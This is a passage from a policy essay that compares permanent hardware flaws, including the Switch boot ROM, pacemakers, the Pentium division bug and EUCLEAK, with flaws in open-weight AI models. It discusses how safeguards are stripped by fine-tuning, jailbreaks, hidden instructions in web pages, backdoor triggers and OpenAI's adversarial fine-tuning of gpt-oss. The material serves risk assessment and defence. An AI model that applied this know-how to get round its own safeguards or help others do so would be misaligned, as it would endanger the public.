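Someone who removes a model's safeguards to misuse it is in the same position as a Switch owner who used Fusée Gelée, except that the misuse can harm anyone, not just Nintendo and the games companies. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

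Updates do little to stop someone who wants a model's help with a crime. *Can Open Be Too Open?* compares this with ordinary software, where a flaw usually endangers whoever runs the program, so users have a reason to install the repair. A criminal has no reason to install a version of the model that refuses to help. Honest users who update do not reduce the danger either, because the criminal was not going to attack them through their copies.

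Nintendo could ban modified consoles from its online network, which many owners wanted to use. Developers of open-weight models lack this advantage because a model can run on a computer with no connection to its developer. Tse and colleagues note that developers therefore cannot see patterns of abuse or trace a particular case back to its source.

The cardiac implants are a better precedent when the holder is the one in danger. A patient with an insecure pacemaker did not choose the flaw and gains nothing from it. The same is true of a company whose model contains a backdoor or follows instructions hidden in a web page. If a corrected version works, it protects every holder who installs it. The developer must still get it to people who have not asked for it, as Abbott had to.

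In some ways the developer's task is harder than Abbott's. Abbott could write to its patients' doctors, whereas a developer may not know who has downloaded its model, and some people run it offline and never see a notice. A holder who has fine-tuned the old weights may be unable to apply the update, or the update may break the system built around them. But replacing a model does not require surgery, so the holder can switch to another one. In this respect the exchange of the MiniMed pumps is the closer precedent.

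The kind of flaw largely determines which hardware case applies:

| Problem | Who is at risk | Closer hardware case | What a corrected version can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that a holder removes on purpose | Other people | Switch | Very little, since the attacker keeps the old version |
| Dangerous capability | Other people | Switch | Very little, for the same reason |
| Jailbreak by someone with his own copy | Other people | Switch | Very little |
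| Jailbreak by a customer of a deployer | The deployer and other people | Between the two | Protect that service if the deployer installs it |
| Hidden instructions in material the model reads | The holder and the holder's customers | Implant | Protect those who install it |
| Backdoor in the original weights | The holder and the holder's customers | Implant | Protect those who install it |
| Memorised private data | The people whose data it is | Neither | Keep the data out of new copies only |

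A single release can pose several of these problems at once. If a developer publishes a new version that resists both hidden instructions and requests for help with weapons, the resistance to hidden instructions will protect the companies that adopt it. The resistance to weapons requests will do almost nothing about attackers who already have the old weights, although it may stop a casual user who downloads the new version and doesn't know how to remove the safeguards. Wide adoption therefore reduces the risk from some flaws more than others. The quarter of Abbott's patients who had the new firmware were safer even while the rest lacked it, but if three quarters of a model's users switched to a corrected version, the attackers would probably be among those who didn't.

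### What users gain from permanence

The control that let OpenAI withdraw a bad version of GPT-4o would also let it withdraw a version that people relied on. A vendor can also change a hosted model without telling its users, which may prevent a researcher from repeating an experiment. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own machines can be sure they have the same version each time. Tse and colleagues point out that other researchers can check a developer's claims by testing the same weights and comparing the results. To reproduce the training, however, the researchers would also need the data and the code.

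Published weights also allow research that a vendor might not permit or support. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study safety on a model close to the best available. Some of this work requires access to the numbers inside the model, which an ordinary customer of a closed service doesn't have.

Independence from the vendor matters to governments as well. *Can Open Be Too Open?* cites American export controls that temporarily restricted access to two closed Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. No government could have cut off a foreign user who already had the weights and the computers to run them. The independence is only partial, because a country that cannot train its own models will still need someone else's when the old ones fall behind. It is still a real benefit, but it depends on released weights being impossible to recall,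 which is also why a dangerous release cannot be undone. A technical means of recalling weights would therefore remove both the danger and the benefit.

Permanence has fewer benefits in the hardware cases than it does with open weights. Owners of early Switches could run their own programs, but only because Nintendo had made a mistake, and a pacemaker did not have to be insecure to be durable. People often choose an open-weight model precisely because its developer cannot take it back.

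### How much risk one more release adds

Some people accept that weights are permanent but argue that a new release changes little, because attackers already have other tools. NTIA uses the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond that from closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights that are already public. In 2024 it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, but it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if their capabilities grew. OpenAI relied on a similar argument for gpt-oss, after its tests indicated that existing open models were nearly as capable in biology. Temkin had also made a version of this argument when she published the Switch exploit, which other people already had.

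*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions on weights miss the main problem. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models online, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too. The paper proposes that governments concentrate on the computing hardware needed to train and run models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* agrees that closed models share the weakness, but adds that removing safeguards is far cheaper with public weights and cannot be reversed. This difference seems decisive for the comparison. The two kinds of release do not carry the same risk even if the same attack works on both, because a company that discovers abuse of its fine-tuning service can close the account and delete the altered model.

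The argument from marginal risk also has limits. NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one, and that evidence of a new model's dangers may appear only after its release. Applying the test repeatedly creates a further problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Small increases in risk that are each acceptable can therefore add up to a large one, and nobody can take back the earlier releases.

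Özcan and colleagues observe that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety while the models keep improving. The absence of recorded attacks on pacemakers was similarly weak evidence that the devices were safe.

The marginal argument is strongest for a model no more capable than those already public, because an attacker who couldn't get it would use another. It is weaker for the most capable open model yet released. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a closed model will often have had the same abilities first. But the vendor of a closed model can monitor customers and close their accounts, so the developer of the most capable open model can't claim, as Temkin could, that attackers already have an equivalent they can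 use without supervision.

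## What checking before shipment can establish for a chip and for a model

Chip makers and developers of open-weight models can correct mistakes only before release. Until then, both can test the product and let outsiders examine it. A chip maker can also prove mathematically that certain mistakes are absent. Such a proof covers every possible input, but only for a rule that somebody has written down, and only if its assumptions are true. Nobody has a complete rule for harmful behaviour in a model, so developers have to rely on tests and careful choice of training data.

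### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The Pentium calculated a quotient two bits at a time and took each new digit from a table built into the chip. Five entries in the table held 0 where they should have held 2. Most divisions never reached those entries, but when one did, the answer was slightly off. The Pentium gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374, when the correct answer is 1.33382.

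Intel estimated that one in 9 billion random divisions would go wrong, and that an ordinary spreadsheet user would therefore get an error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip but also made a competing processor, estimated one error every 24 days. It assumed that people do far more divisions, and pointed out that the numbers they type into spreadsheets are not random and hit the bad entries in the chip's division table more often.

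Nobody could correct the table in a chip that a customer already had. Intel at first offered replacements only to people who could show they needed accurate division. In December 1994 it began offering them to anyone who asked, and it took a charge of $475 million.

Random testing would have been a poor way to find this flaw. At the error rate Intel gave, testers would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. In the following years Intel put much more effort into formal verification, which proves that a design obeys a written rule for every input. Division suits this method because its rule is short: the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, must equal the original number, and the remainder must be smaller than the divisor. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and other Intel engineers reported that they now relied mainly on proof to check the part of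 the Core i7 processor that does arithmetic, and that they had dropped much of the usual testing there.

### Proving that boot code is memory safe

Engineers can apply the same approach to boot code, the first code a machine runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, did this for its data centres in work it first presented in 2018. In *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers*, Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2020) explain why boot code is difficult to test in the ordinary way. Engineers can observe it only through debug ports and can rarely step through it line by line. Adding instructions to record what the code does may make it too large for its ROM.

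They used a model checker called CBMC, which turns a program and a rule into one large logical formula. The formula has a solution only if some input makes the program break the rule, so CBMC searches for one. If it finds a solution, the engineer gets an example of the failure. If it shows that no solution exists, the program obeys the rule for every input.

Loops are the main complication, because a program may repeat a loop any number of times. CBMC copies out the body of each loop up to a limit the engineer sets, and separately checks that the program can never exceed that limit. The AWS code had 98 loops, and the engineers could work out a firm limit for each.

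The rule they chose was memory safety. A memory-safe program never writes past the end of a buffer, never follows an empty pointer, and never uses a pointer to memory that nobody has allocated. The engineers proved this for 783 lines of code that prepare the machine and load the next program. The proof covers every configuration of the machine and its devices, all three places from which it can load the next program, and any contents that program might have. It took about ten minutes on one processor core. The result depends on four assumptions:

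- The two buffers that hold incoming code are 1,024 bytes each.
- The routines for cryptography, checksums and printing can return any value but change nothing else in memory.
- The routines that copy and fill memory behave like CBMC's built-in versions of them.
- A loop that flashes the console lights after a failed start does no harm.

Some of these simplifications make the result stronger, because small buffers overflow more easily than large ones and a routine that may return anything covers more cases than the real one. Others leave a gap. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the proof could miss a memory error inside one of the simple routines, so somebody would have to check those routines separately.

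CBMC needed some information that was not in the program. A separate file, the linker script, determines where code and data go in memory, and CBMC reported errors that did not exist until the engineers extended it to read this file. A proof about boot code therefore depends on an accurate description of the machine as well as on the code.

The method has since spread within AWS. In the talk *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code*, Tuttle, one of the engineers, counts more than 800 memory-safety proofs in more than 18 projects. The proofs run again whenever a developer proposes a change, which can mean 6,000 checks a day. For a ROM, the last run matters most, because the code never changes afterward and so a valid proof stays valid for the life of the chip.

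### The Switch flaw as a rule to check

The flaw in the Switch's boot ROM would have been a good target for a model checker. Suppose the host requests *r* bytes, the ROM has *a* bytes available, and it copies *c* bytes. The rule is

*c* ≤ min(*r*, *a*) for every request.

For a status query, *a* is 2. The ROM set *c* equal to *r*, the number of bytes requested, which can be anything from 0 to 65,535. It therefore obeyed the rule for requests of 0, 1 or 2 bytes and broke it for the other 65,533 values. A model checker would have found a failing request almost at once.

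A tester who sent random lengths and measured the responses would also have found the mistake. However, ordinary computers request exactly two bytes, so a console could work with every computer in the laboratory without revealing the mistake. Proof has an advantage over testing because it covers every form of the query, including the three with the mistake. A tester who tried only the form that the ROM handled correctly would have missed the mistake in the others.

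Consoles with the later factory patch would still fail this rule, because the ROM can copy up to 255 bytes when *a* is 2. An engineer who required only that the copy stay clear of the stack would accept the patched ROM. A person has to choose whether the checker enforces the strict rule or the weaker one.

### Where a proof about the code stops

Apple's boot ROM would have been harder to verify than Amazon's code. checkm8 needs at least two USB sessions, because the first leaves an outdated address behind and the second writes to it. An engineer who checked one session at a time, each starting from clean memory, would have found nothing wrong. The ROM also accepts an unlimited number of sessions, so no fixed limit on the loop covers every case, and CBMC would have reported that the limit was too low. To cover any number of sessions, the engineer would have had to prove that each one leaves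 memory in a safe state for the next, and the attempt would probably have exposed the uncleared address.

usbliter8 is a more serious problem for this kind of proof because, as The Hacker News reported, its root cause is in the USB controller's hardware. A proof about the ROM's code that assumed a correct controller would have missed it.

Cook and colleagues at Amazon were more cautious about hardware. They let a device return any value when the code read from it, and the code still had no memory errors. But their model does not cover writes that a device makes on its own, so it would not have been enough for Apple's chips. There, the faulty controller makes the bad write to memory, and no instruction in the ROM does.

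An engineer could still have caught the danger without knowing about the bug, by assuming that the controller may write anywhere the chip's memory protection allows. On the A12 and A13, a proof under this assumption would have failed, pointing to the protection that the boot ROM left in bypass mode. A manufacturer that cannot inspect a part it buys can therefore verify its own design assuming that the part misbehaves. This takes more work and may flag faults that never occur, but the manufacturer doesn't have to guess which fault to look for.

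### EUCLEAK and 14 years of certification

Many chip makers also pay for independent evaluation. A secure element is a small chip that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them, even to someone holding the device. Passports, bank cards and security keys contain such chips. Accredited laboratories evaluate them under an international scheme called Common Criteria, which grades resistance to attack from 1 to 5.

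In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) described a flaw in the cryptographic library of Infineon, one of the largest makers of these chips. He estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 evaluations at grade 4 or 5, and nearly 30 further reviews to keep certificates up to date.

The flaw affects a common method of signing data. To sign a message, the chip chooses a secret random number *k* that it uses only once. It computes a first part of the signature, *r*, from *k*, and then a second part:

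*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *d* is the private key and *N* is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

Infineon's library calculated *k*⁻¹ with a series of divisions whose duration depended on the secret number *k*. Roche held a probe close to the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signals and recovered *k* from the timing. He needed a few minutes with the device and then about 24 hours of computation, which he thought more engineering could cut to less than an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, although he believed the cheaper one in the basic equipment would have been good enough.

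Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to prove their identity when logging in. An attacker who extracts the key for an account can make a copy of the device that works for that account. Yubico, the manufacturer, replaced Infineon's library with its own in May 2024, but owners cannot update the firmware on YubiKeys they already have. NinjaLab, Roche's company, still advised people to keep using the devices because they protect against fake login pages and the attack requires physical access, money and skill.

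About 80 evaluations missed a flaw that one researcher found in two years. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. The evaluations were therefore probably far from independent, or each had a much smaller chance of success. Both are plausible. The laboratories were examining closely related versions of the same code, and an evaluator may have had little reason to re-examine a calculation that others had accepted. Roche wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously shown an implementation of this algorithm to be vulnerable in this way. He examined it only after failing to find a weakness in a more obvious part of the calculation.

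Infineon's library also produced correct signatures, so neither a proof of correct arithmetic nor a proof of memory safety would have exposed the flaw. Engineers would have needed a separate rule that the running time must not depend on *k*. Cryptographers knew that rule well, and Roche was surprised that the chip broke it. Certification can establish that competent people spent a limited time looking for known kinds of weakness. Infineon wrote a corrected version of the library, and according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, manufacturers had to update the software on some products certified by the German authorities and have those products certified again.

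### Why a model has no complete rule

The USB standard specifies how many bytes the Switch should return, but no document specifies as precisely which of a model's answers are harmful. The same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a doctor treat patients or help someone start an outbreak, depending on who asks and what they already know. Developers can write rules for narrow matters, such as never printing a particular password, but these rules cover few of their concerns about a release.

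A proof about published weights would also not apply to altered copies. A developer therefore has to test what the model can do after a determined person has modified it. Casper and colleagues call such tests tampering evaluations and regard them as necessary for assessing the real risk of a release. They list many possible modifications besides fine-tuning, including removing some of the weights, merging two models, and training another model on the first one's answers.

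### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a well-equipped attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and computer hacking, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning.

They first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it to use programming tools and solve "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success.

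The researchers compared the altered model with other open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. It did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. The altered gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but it did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

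This was a much better test than asking the unmodified model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, since an attacker would remove the refusals. OpenAI also had more expertise and better training tools than most attackers would have. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI itself designed and ran the test used to decide whether it could release its own product.

The conclusion is also limited to what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the model in 2025 with that year's training methods and search tools. People can apply newer methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist. Casper and colleagues point out that a little extra training, or letting a model reason for longer, has sometimes raised performance well above what the developer advertised. A developer can allow for this by requiring a wide margin below the danger level, though nobody knows how wide it should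 be.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They added that, without common standards, a developer could choose attacks that its safeguards happen to withstand.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can also try to keep the model from learning what an attacker wants. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats and others on the unfiltered data. A quick search for suspicious terms cleared most documents, and a slower classifier, itself a small language model, judged the rest. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also discarded many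 harmless documents.

The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the others and did about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially, lasting more than ten times as long, by the researchers' measure, as models with safeguards added after training.

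That is a large improvement over earlier defences. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of tamper-resistant training often claim it withstands thousands of training steps, but that when other researchers attack the models, the best withstand only several hundred. Even a defence that survives thousands of steps may add little time or expense for an attacker, since an attack of that length can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text may be a bigger obstacle than the computing, but nobody has established how big.

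Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers included a relevant passage in the prompt. An attacker could supply a textbook or connect the model to a search engine. A model without background knowledge might search badly, as people do in unfamiliar fields, but Casper and colleagues found no direct test of this in large models.

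Filtering also appears to have failed in gpt-oss. OpenAI had removed some dangerous biological material before training, but Casper and colleagues cite the study by Wallace and colleagues as evidence that this filter was ineffective. They suspect that a filter's details matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish enough to compare filters. Web search may partly explain the result in gpt-oss, because the model could use it during OpenAI's test to look up what the filter had removed.

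The results so far suggest that filtering works best on a whole technical field. It does little to make a model less toxic or more inclined to refuse, and it works poorly on very narrow scientific topics. It may be unsuitable for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that get past the filter, so success with a 6.9-billion-parameter model does not guarantee success with a trillion-parameter one. O'Brien co-wrote the survey and is the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, but the survey reports the method's failures as well as its successes.

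A bad filter is like a mistake in a chip mask, because the developer may discover it only at the end of an expensive production run. The developer may then have to retrain the model from the beginning, but can still do so if it tests the model before publishing the weights.

### What 10,000 clean tests allow

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 random requests and sees no harmful answer. Using the same calculation as for pacemakers earlier, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.03%. That limit would still allow about 3,000 failures in 10 million similar uses.

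| Random tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in 10 million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. Whether 3,000 failures would matter depends on what they are. A developer could accept 3,000 rude answers, but not 3,000 sets of working instructions for a weapon.

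The limit applies only if later requests resemble the test requests, and IBM and Intel disagreed about the same point. Attackers look for requests that get past the safeguards. If one request in a million does, a developer who tests 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of finding one. An attacker with his own copy of the model can run a million requests automatically, which gives him a 63% chance, and he can improve his chances by using the weights to guide the search. He can then reuse and share any request that works. For the people he shares it with, the safeguards may fail almost every time, although the model has not changed.

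Backdoors are the worst case of this problem. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and random testing has practically no chance of finding the right one. Developers therefore also need testers who search for failures as an attacker would, and people who examine the training data and weights directly. This work finds more failures than random testing, but it can't set a comparable upper limit on the failure rate, because nobody knows how skilled the testers are relative to future attackers.

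Random tests are still useful for harms that ordinary people encounter by accident, such as bad medical advice. The developer can draw test requests for these harms from real use, so the result of the calculation applies to real use too.

### Offering a model through an API first

A developer can get such requests by running the model on its own servers before it publishes the weights. Customers use the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. During this period the developer can see how people use the model and can still change or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The Switch had a similar period, which ended when the factory blocked further ROM patches.

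For this reason, Casper and colleagues recommend increasing access in stages. One stage can be a service that lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. A company that intends to keep its weights private would try to block harmful training data there. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company about to publish its weights would usually do better to allow it, because the company would then get a more realistic view of what people will do with their own copies. This is sensible only if the company watches closely and keeps any dangerous fine-tuned models on its servers.

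A developer could also choose an intermediate form of release, such as giving users most of the weights and keeping the rest on its own server. This might let the developer keep some control for longer, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with its help. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the largest open models have more than 10,000 times as many.

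During an API period, the developer will learn most about accidents, common complaints and careless misuse. A longer period would not change this, because someone planning a crime has good reason to wait for the weights, which they can use without supervision. To learn about serious tampering, the developer has to attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and use the API period to do it.

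In October 2026, Mistral released Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, through its API before publishing the weights. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) records that a public preview opened on 6 October, with the open weights "coming soon". *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 27 October as the planned date for the weights, but Mistral published them on 29 October.

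Mistral changed the model's weights between the start of the preview and their publication. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that Mistral had trained the model for three more weeks and raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral thanked preview users for their feedback and described better coding, cybersecurity and reasoning efficiency. These announced improvements in performance do not establish that Mistral found a safety flaw during the preview, or that tests for misuse altered what it published.

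A 23-day preview is long enough to notice a fault that many customers encounter. It is short compared with the two years Roche spent on Infineon's chips, and a hidden backdoor could easily go unnoticed for longer. The extra training may have accidentally weakened safeguards, and a model that has become better at defending computers may also have become better at attacking them. Safety tests on the 6 October version would therefore not show what the 29 October version could do. A developer that keeps improving a model during its preview needs to stop early enough to repeat the tests on the exact weights it will publish.

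## Protections placed around a part that cannot be fixed

Testing before release misses some flaws, as the evaluations of Infineon's chips did. Once a product is in use, its vendor and customers can still put compensating controls around the faulty part. How well such a control works depends mainly on whether an attacker has to pass through it. It also matters who operates the control and how much it inconveniences legitimate users.

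| Protection | Who operates it | Whether an attacker must pass through it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Secure Enclave | Nobody, since it works automatically | Yes, to read data that the passcode protects | An owner who forgets the passcode can lose the data |
| Nintendo's network bans | Nintendo | Only to go online | A second-hand buyer may get a banned console |
| Radio shield for an implant | The patient | Yes, while the patient wears it | One more device to wear and charge |
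| Filters and limits around an AI model | The deployer | Only in that deployer's service | Some wrongly refused requests and less capable tools |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Only to buy from a company that screens | Delays and identity checks |

### A separate processor inside the phone

In 2013 the security company Trail of Bits used an earlier boot ROM exploit to guess iPhone passcodes and read the owners' data. Apple has since put a Secure Enclave in every iPhone from the 5s onward. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a small processor with its own protected memory, its own boot ROM and a random key fused into the chip at the factory. Software in the Enclave can have the hardware encrypt or decrypt data with that key, but cannot read the key.

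The keys to the owner's files depend on both the fused key and the passcode. An attacker who takes over the main processor with checkm8 therefore still needs the Enclave and the passcode to decrypt the files. Moving the storage to another machine doesn't help, because the fused key stays in the original device. In *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), written on the day checkm8 came out, Trail of Bits noted that Apple had planned the Enclave with another boot ROM exploit in mind, but could not yet tell how much access checkm8 gave to the Enclave. The oldest phones on the checkm8 list, such as the iPhone 4S, have no Enclave and so lack the protection that Hatleback and colleagues later credited to it.

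The attacker can still guess the passcode, so the Enclave counts attempts and imposes delays. Devices first released in autumn 2020 or later also have a separate storage chip that keeps its own count and erases the protected data after too many failures (ten on an iPhone). Ten guesses at a randomly chosen six-digit passcode have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, though many people choose passcodes that are easier to guess. All the iPhones that usbliter8 affects came out before that chip, so they rely on the Enclave's own limits. Trail of Bits advised people to use a longer passcode that includes letters.

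Apple could also strengthen this barrier after sale, because the Enclave's operating system, unlike its boot ROM, can be updated. With iOS 14, Apple added a check for phones that had started in DFU mode, the recovery mode that checkm8 needs. According to the developers of checkra1n, the jailbreak built on checkm8, the Enclave on A10 and later chips deliberately crashes such a phone if it receives a request to decrypt user data. The developers initially released their iOS 14 version only for the A9 and older chips.

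Katalov (2022), in *iOS 16*, described how Apple's restrictions affected Elcomsoft's forensic work. Under iOS 14, investigators had to remove the passcode from an iPhone 7, 8 or X in the settings before they could extract data with checkm8, and removing it altered the evidence. On the iPhone 8 and X, iOS 16 blocked checkm8 from accessing user data if the owner had set a passcode at any time since first setting up the phone, even if it had since been removed. Some of Elcomsoft's competitors had announced support for iOS 16 based on its test versions, but the final release contained the new restriction. Jailbreak developers and forensic companies wanted these restrictions to fail, which makes their reports that the restrictions worked more credible.

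From the A12 on, part of this check is in the hardware. When the phone enters DFU mode, the main boot ROM records this in a register. Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* explains that the Enclave's boot ROM then locks a setting that the passcode-protected keys depend on, and nothing can change the setting while it is locked. Usbliter8 also starts from DFU mode, so it is the kind of attack this lock is meant to withstand.

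According to MacRumors, Paradigm Shift said that usbliter8 does not affect the Secure Enclave directly, but that control of the boot ROM opens more ways to attack it. The Hacker News also found no compromise of the Enclave in the published research, though this does not establish that the Enclave is safe. Magnet had reportedly used the same flaw to let its customers into iPhones, but it is unclear from the reports whether the customers also needed the passcode or a second exploit.

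Like the main boot ROM, the Enclave's is permanent and can have flaws. In 2020 9to5Mac reported that the Chinese hacking group Pangu had found an unpatchable flaw in the Enclave on every chip from the A7 to the A11. The Loop (2020) added that Apple had corrected the design from the A12 on, and that an attacker needed physical access. The checkra1n developers used a published Enclave vulnerability called blackbird to switch off the iOS 14 restriction on the A10 and A10X. They were unsure whether it would work on the A11, and two years later Katalov wrote that nobody had found such a vulnerability for that chip. The early reports may have been wrong about the A11, or the flaw may exist there without a published exploit.

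Apple later added a protection designed to work even if the Enclave's boot ROM has a vulnerability. Chips from the A13 on have a Boot Monitor, which calculates a running hash of all the code that the Enclave starts. Some of the Enclave's keys depend on that hash, so altered software produces different keys, which cannot unlock the data. usbliter8 affects the boot ROM of both the A12 and the A13, but the A12 has no Boot Monitor and is therefore less well protected.

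### Nintendo's network and the courts

After hackers broke the TSEC, the Switch's security processor, Nintendo had no comparable barrier inside the console, but it still controlled its online service. Each Switch presents its own digital certificate when it connects. Soon after the boot ROM flaw became public in 2018, Nintendo began banning consoles it believed had run pirated games. A banned console still works, but it cannot play online or use Nintendo's shop.

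The ban applies to the console, so it stays in force when the owner sells it. People who never intended to go online lose very little. Nintendo can also ban a console by mistake. In 2025 the gaming press reported that it had banned a man's Switch 2, a later console, after he bought second-hand game cards. Nintendo lifted the ban when he sent proof of the purchase.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the bans reduced piracy. Nintendo claimed in a 2024 lawsuit that people had downloaded *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* more than a million times before its release in 2023. Many of those copies were probably for use on ordinary computers, which a console ban cannot affect. Piracy was evidently still common, but it might have been more common without the bans.

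That lawsuit was against Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, a program that ran Switch games on computers. In March 2024 Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop distributing Yuzu. Two months later GitHub removed more than 8,500 copies of the code at Nintendo's request. Nintendo also pursued Team Xecuter, a group that sold products for unlocking the Switch. One member, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty to two US criminal charges. In February 2022 a court sentenced him to 40 months in prison, and he agreed to pay Nintendo $14.5 million across the criminal case and a civil one.

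Legal action worked best against organised sellers, who had names, customers and income. It is much less practical against thousands of individuals who keep a copy of a program. The same would apply to open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model altered for crime can be taken to court, but someone who runs the same model at home may never be noticed.

### A radio shield worn outside the body

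Patients with an insecure heart implant cannot add a processor to it, but they could in principle carry a separate device that protects it. Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues (2011), in *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats*, built a prototype of such a device, the shield, which a patient might wear as a necklace. They tested it on two Medtronic models, the Virtuoso and the Concerto, both among the product lines that still had no patch for the Conexus flaws in June 2021.

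The shield jams any radio message sent directly to or from the implant. An authorised programmer, the doctor's external computer, communicates with the shield over an encrypted link, and the shield relays messages between the programmer and the implant. The shield therefore has to receive the implant's signal while jamming it for all other receivers.

It does this with two antennas side by side. One transmits random noise, *j*. The other receives, and also transmits a second signal, *x*, which the researchers called the antidote. The receiving antenna picks up

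*y* = *H*₁*j* + *H*₂*x*

where *H*₁ describes how the noise changes on its way through the air from the first antenna, and *H*₂ how the antidote changes on the short wire inside the second. The shield measures both and chooses

*x* = −(*H*₁/*H*₂)*j*

so that the two signals cancel and only the implant's message remains. Because the wire loses far less of the signal than the air does, the antidote can be very weak, about 1/500 of the power of the noise in the prototype. Anywhere else, the signals from the two antennas travel almost the same distance, and the antidote is far too weak to cancel the noise.

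The cancellation was imperfect, reducing the noise by 32 decibels on average, a factor of about 1,600. The researchers set the noise 100 times stronger than the implant's signal, which is the ratio an eavesdropper received. After cancellation, the signal at the shield was about 16 times stronger than the remaining noise.

The implants replied between 2.8 and 3.7 milliseconds after a command, without checking whether the channel was free, which made it easier to time the shield's jamming. To block commands, the shield monitored the channel for the sequence that identifies the implant as the recipient, which includes its serial number. It then jammed the rest of the message. The resulting errors made the message fail a checksum, a built-in test for damaged data, so the implant discarded it.

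The researchers placed each implant under a centimetre of bacon, with minced beef beneath, to imitate a human chest. They put the attacker's radio at 18 positions between 20 centimetres and 30 metres away.

| Test | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper 20 cm away | Not applicable | Almost half the bits wrong, no better than guessing |
| Shield's own reception | Not applicable | 0.2% of the implant's packets lost |
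| Commands at the legal power limit | Implant responded from more than 14 m | No response, even from 20 cm |
| Commands at 100 times the shield's power | Implant responded from up to 27 m | Response only from less than 5 m, with a clear line of sight |

The last row shows the main weakness, which is that an attacker who exceeds the legal limit on transmitting power can still get a command through from nearby. But the shield cuts the range of this attack from 27 metres to 5, which reduces the area from which it is possible by about 97%. The shield also detected every such attempt and raised an alarm, so a patient could move away or ask for help.

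The shield also stops protecting the patient when it is switched off or left at home. Secure Medicine (2011) describes it as one that "fails open". This is deliberate, so that a doctor without credentials can take the necklace off in an emergency. Encryption inside the implant could lock that doctor out. Protection therefore depends on the patient remembering to wear and charge the device, although Gollakota and colleagues expected a battery to last a day or more even under constant attack.

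Existing programmers and home monitors would also have needed a way to communicate with the shield, presumably with the manufacturer's help. The researchers warned that jamming can be illegal, depending on the country and the radio band. No such shield seems to have reached patients, and the FDA did not offer one when it warned about Conexus eight years later. The results show that an outside device could have protected at least two of the unpatched models, but the experiment included no patients.

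### What a deployer can add to an open model

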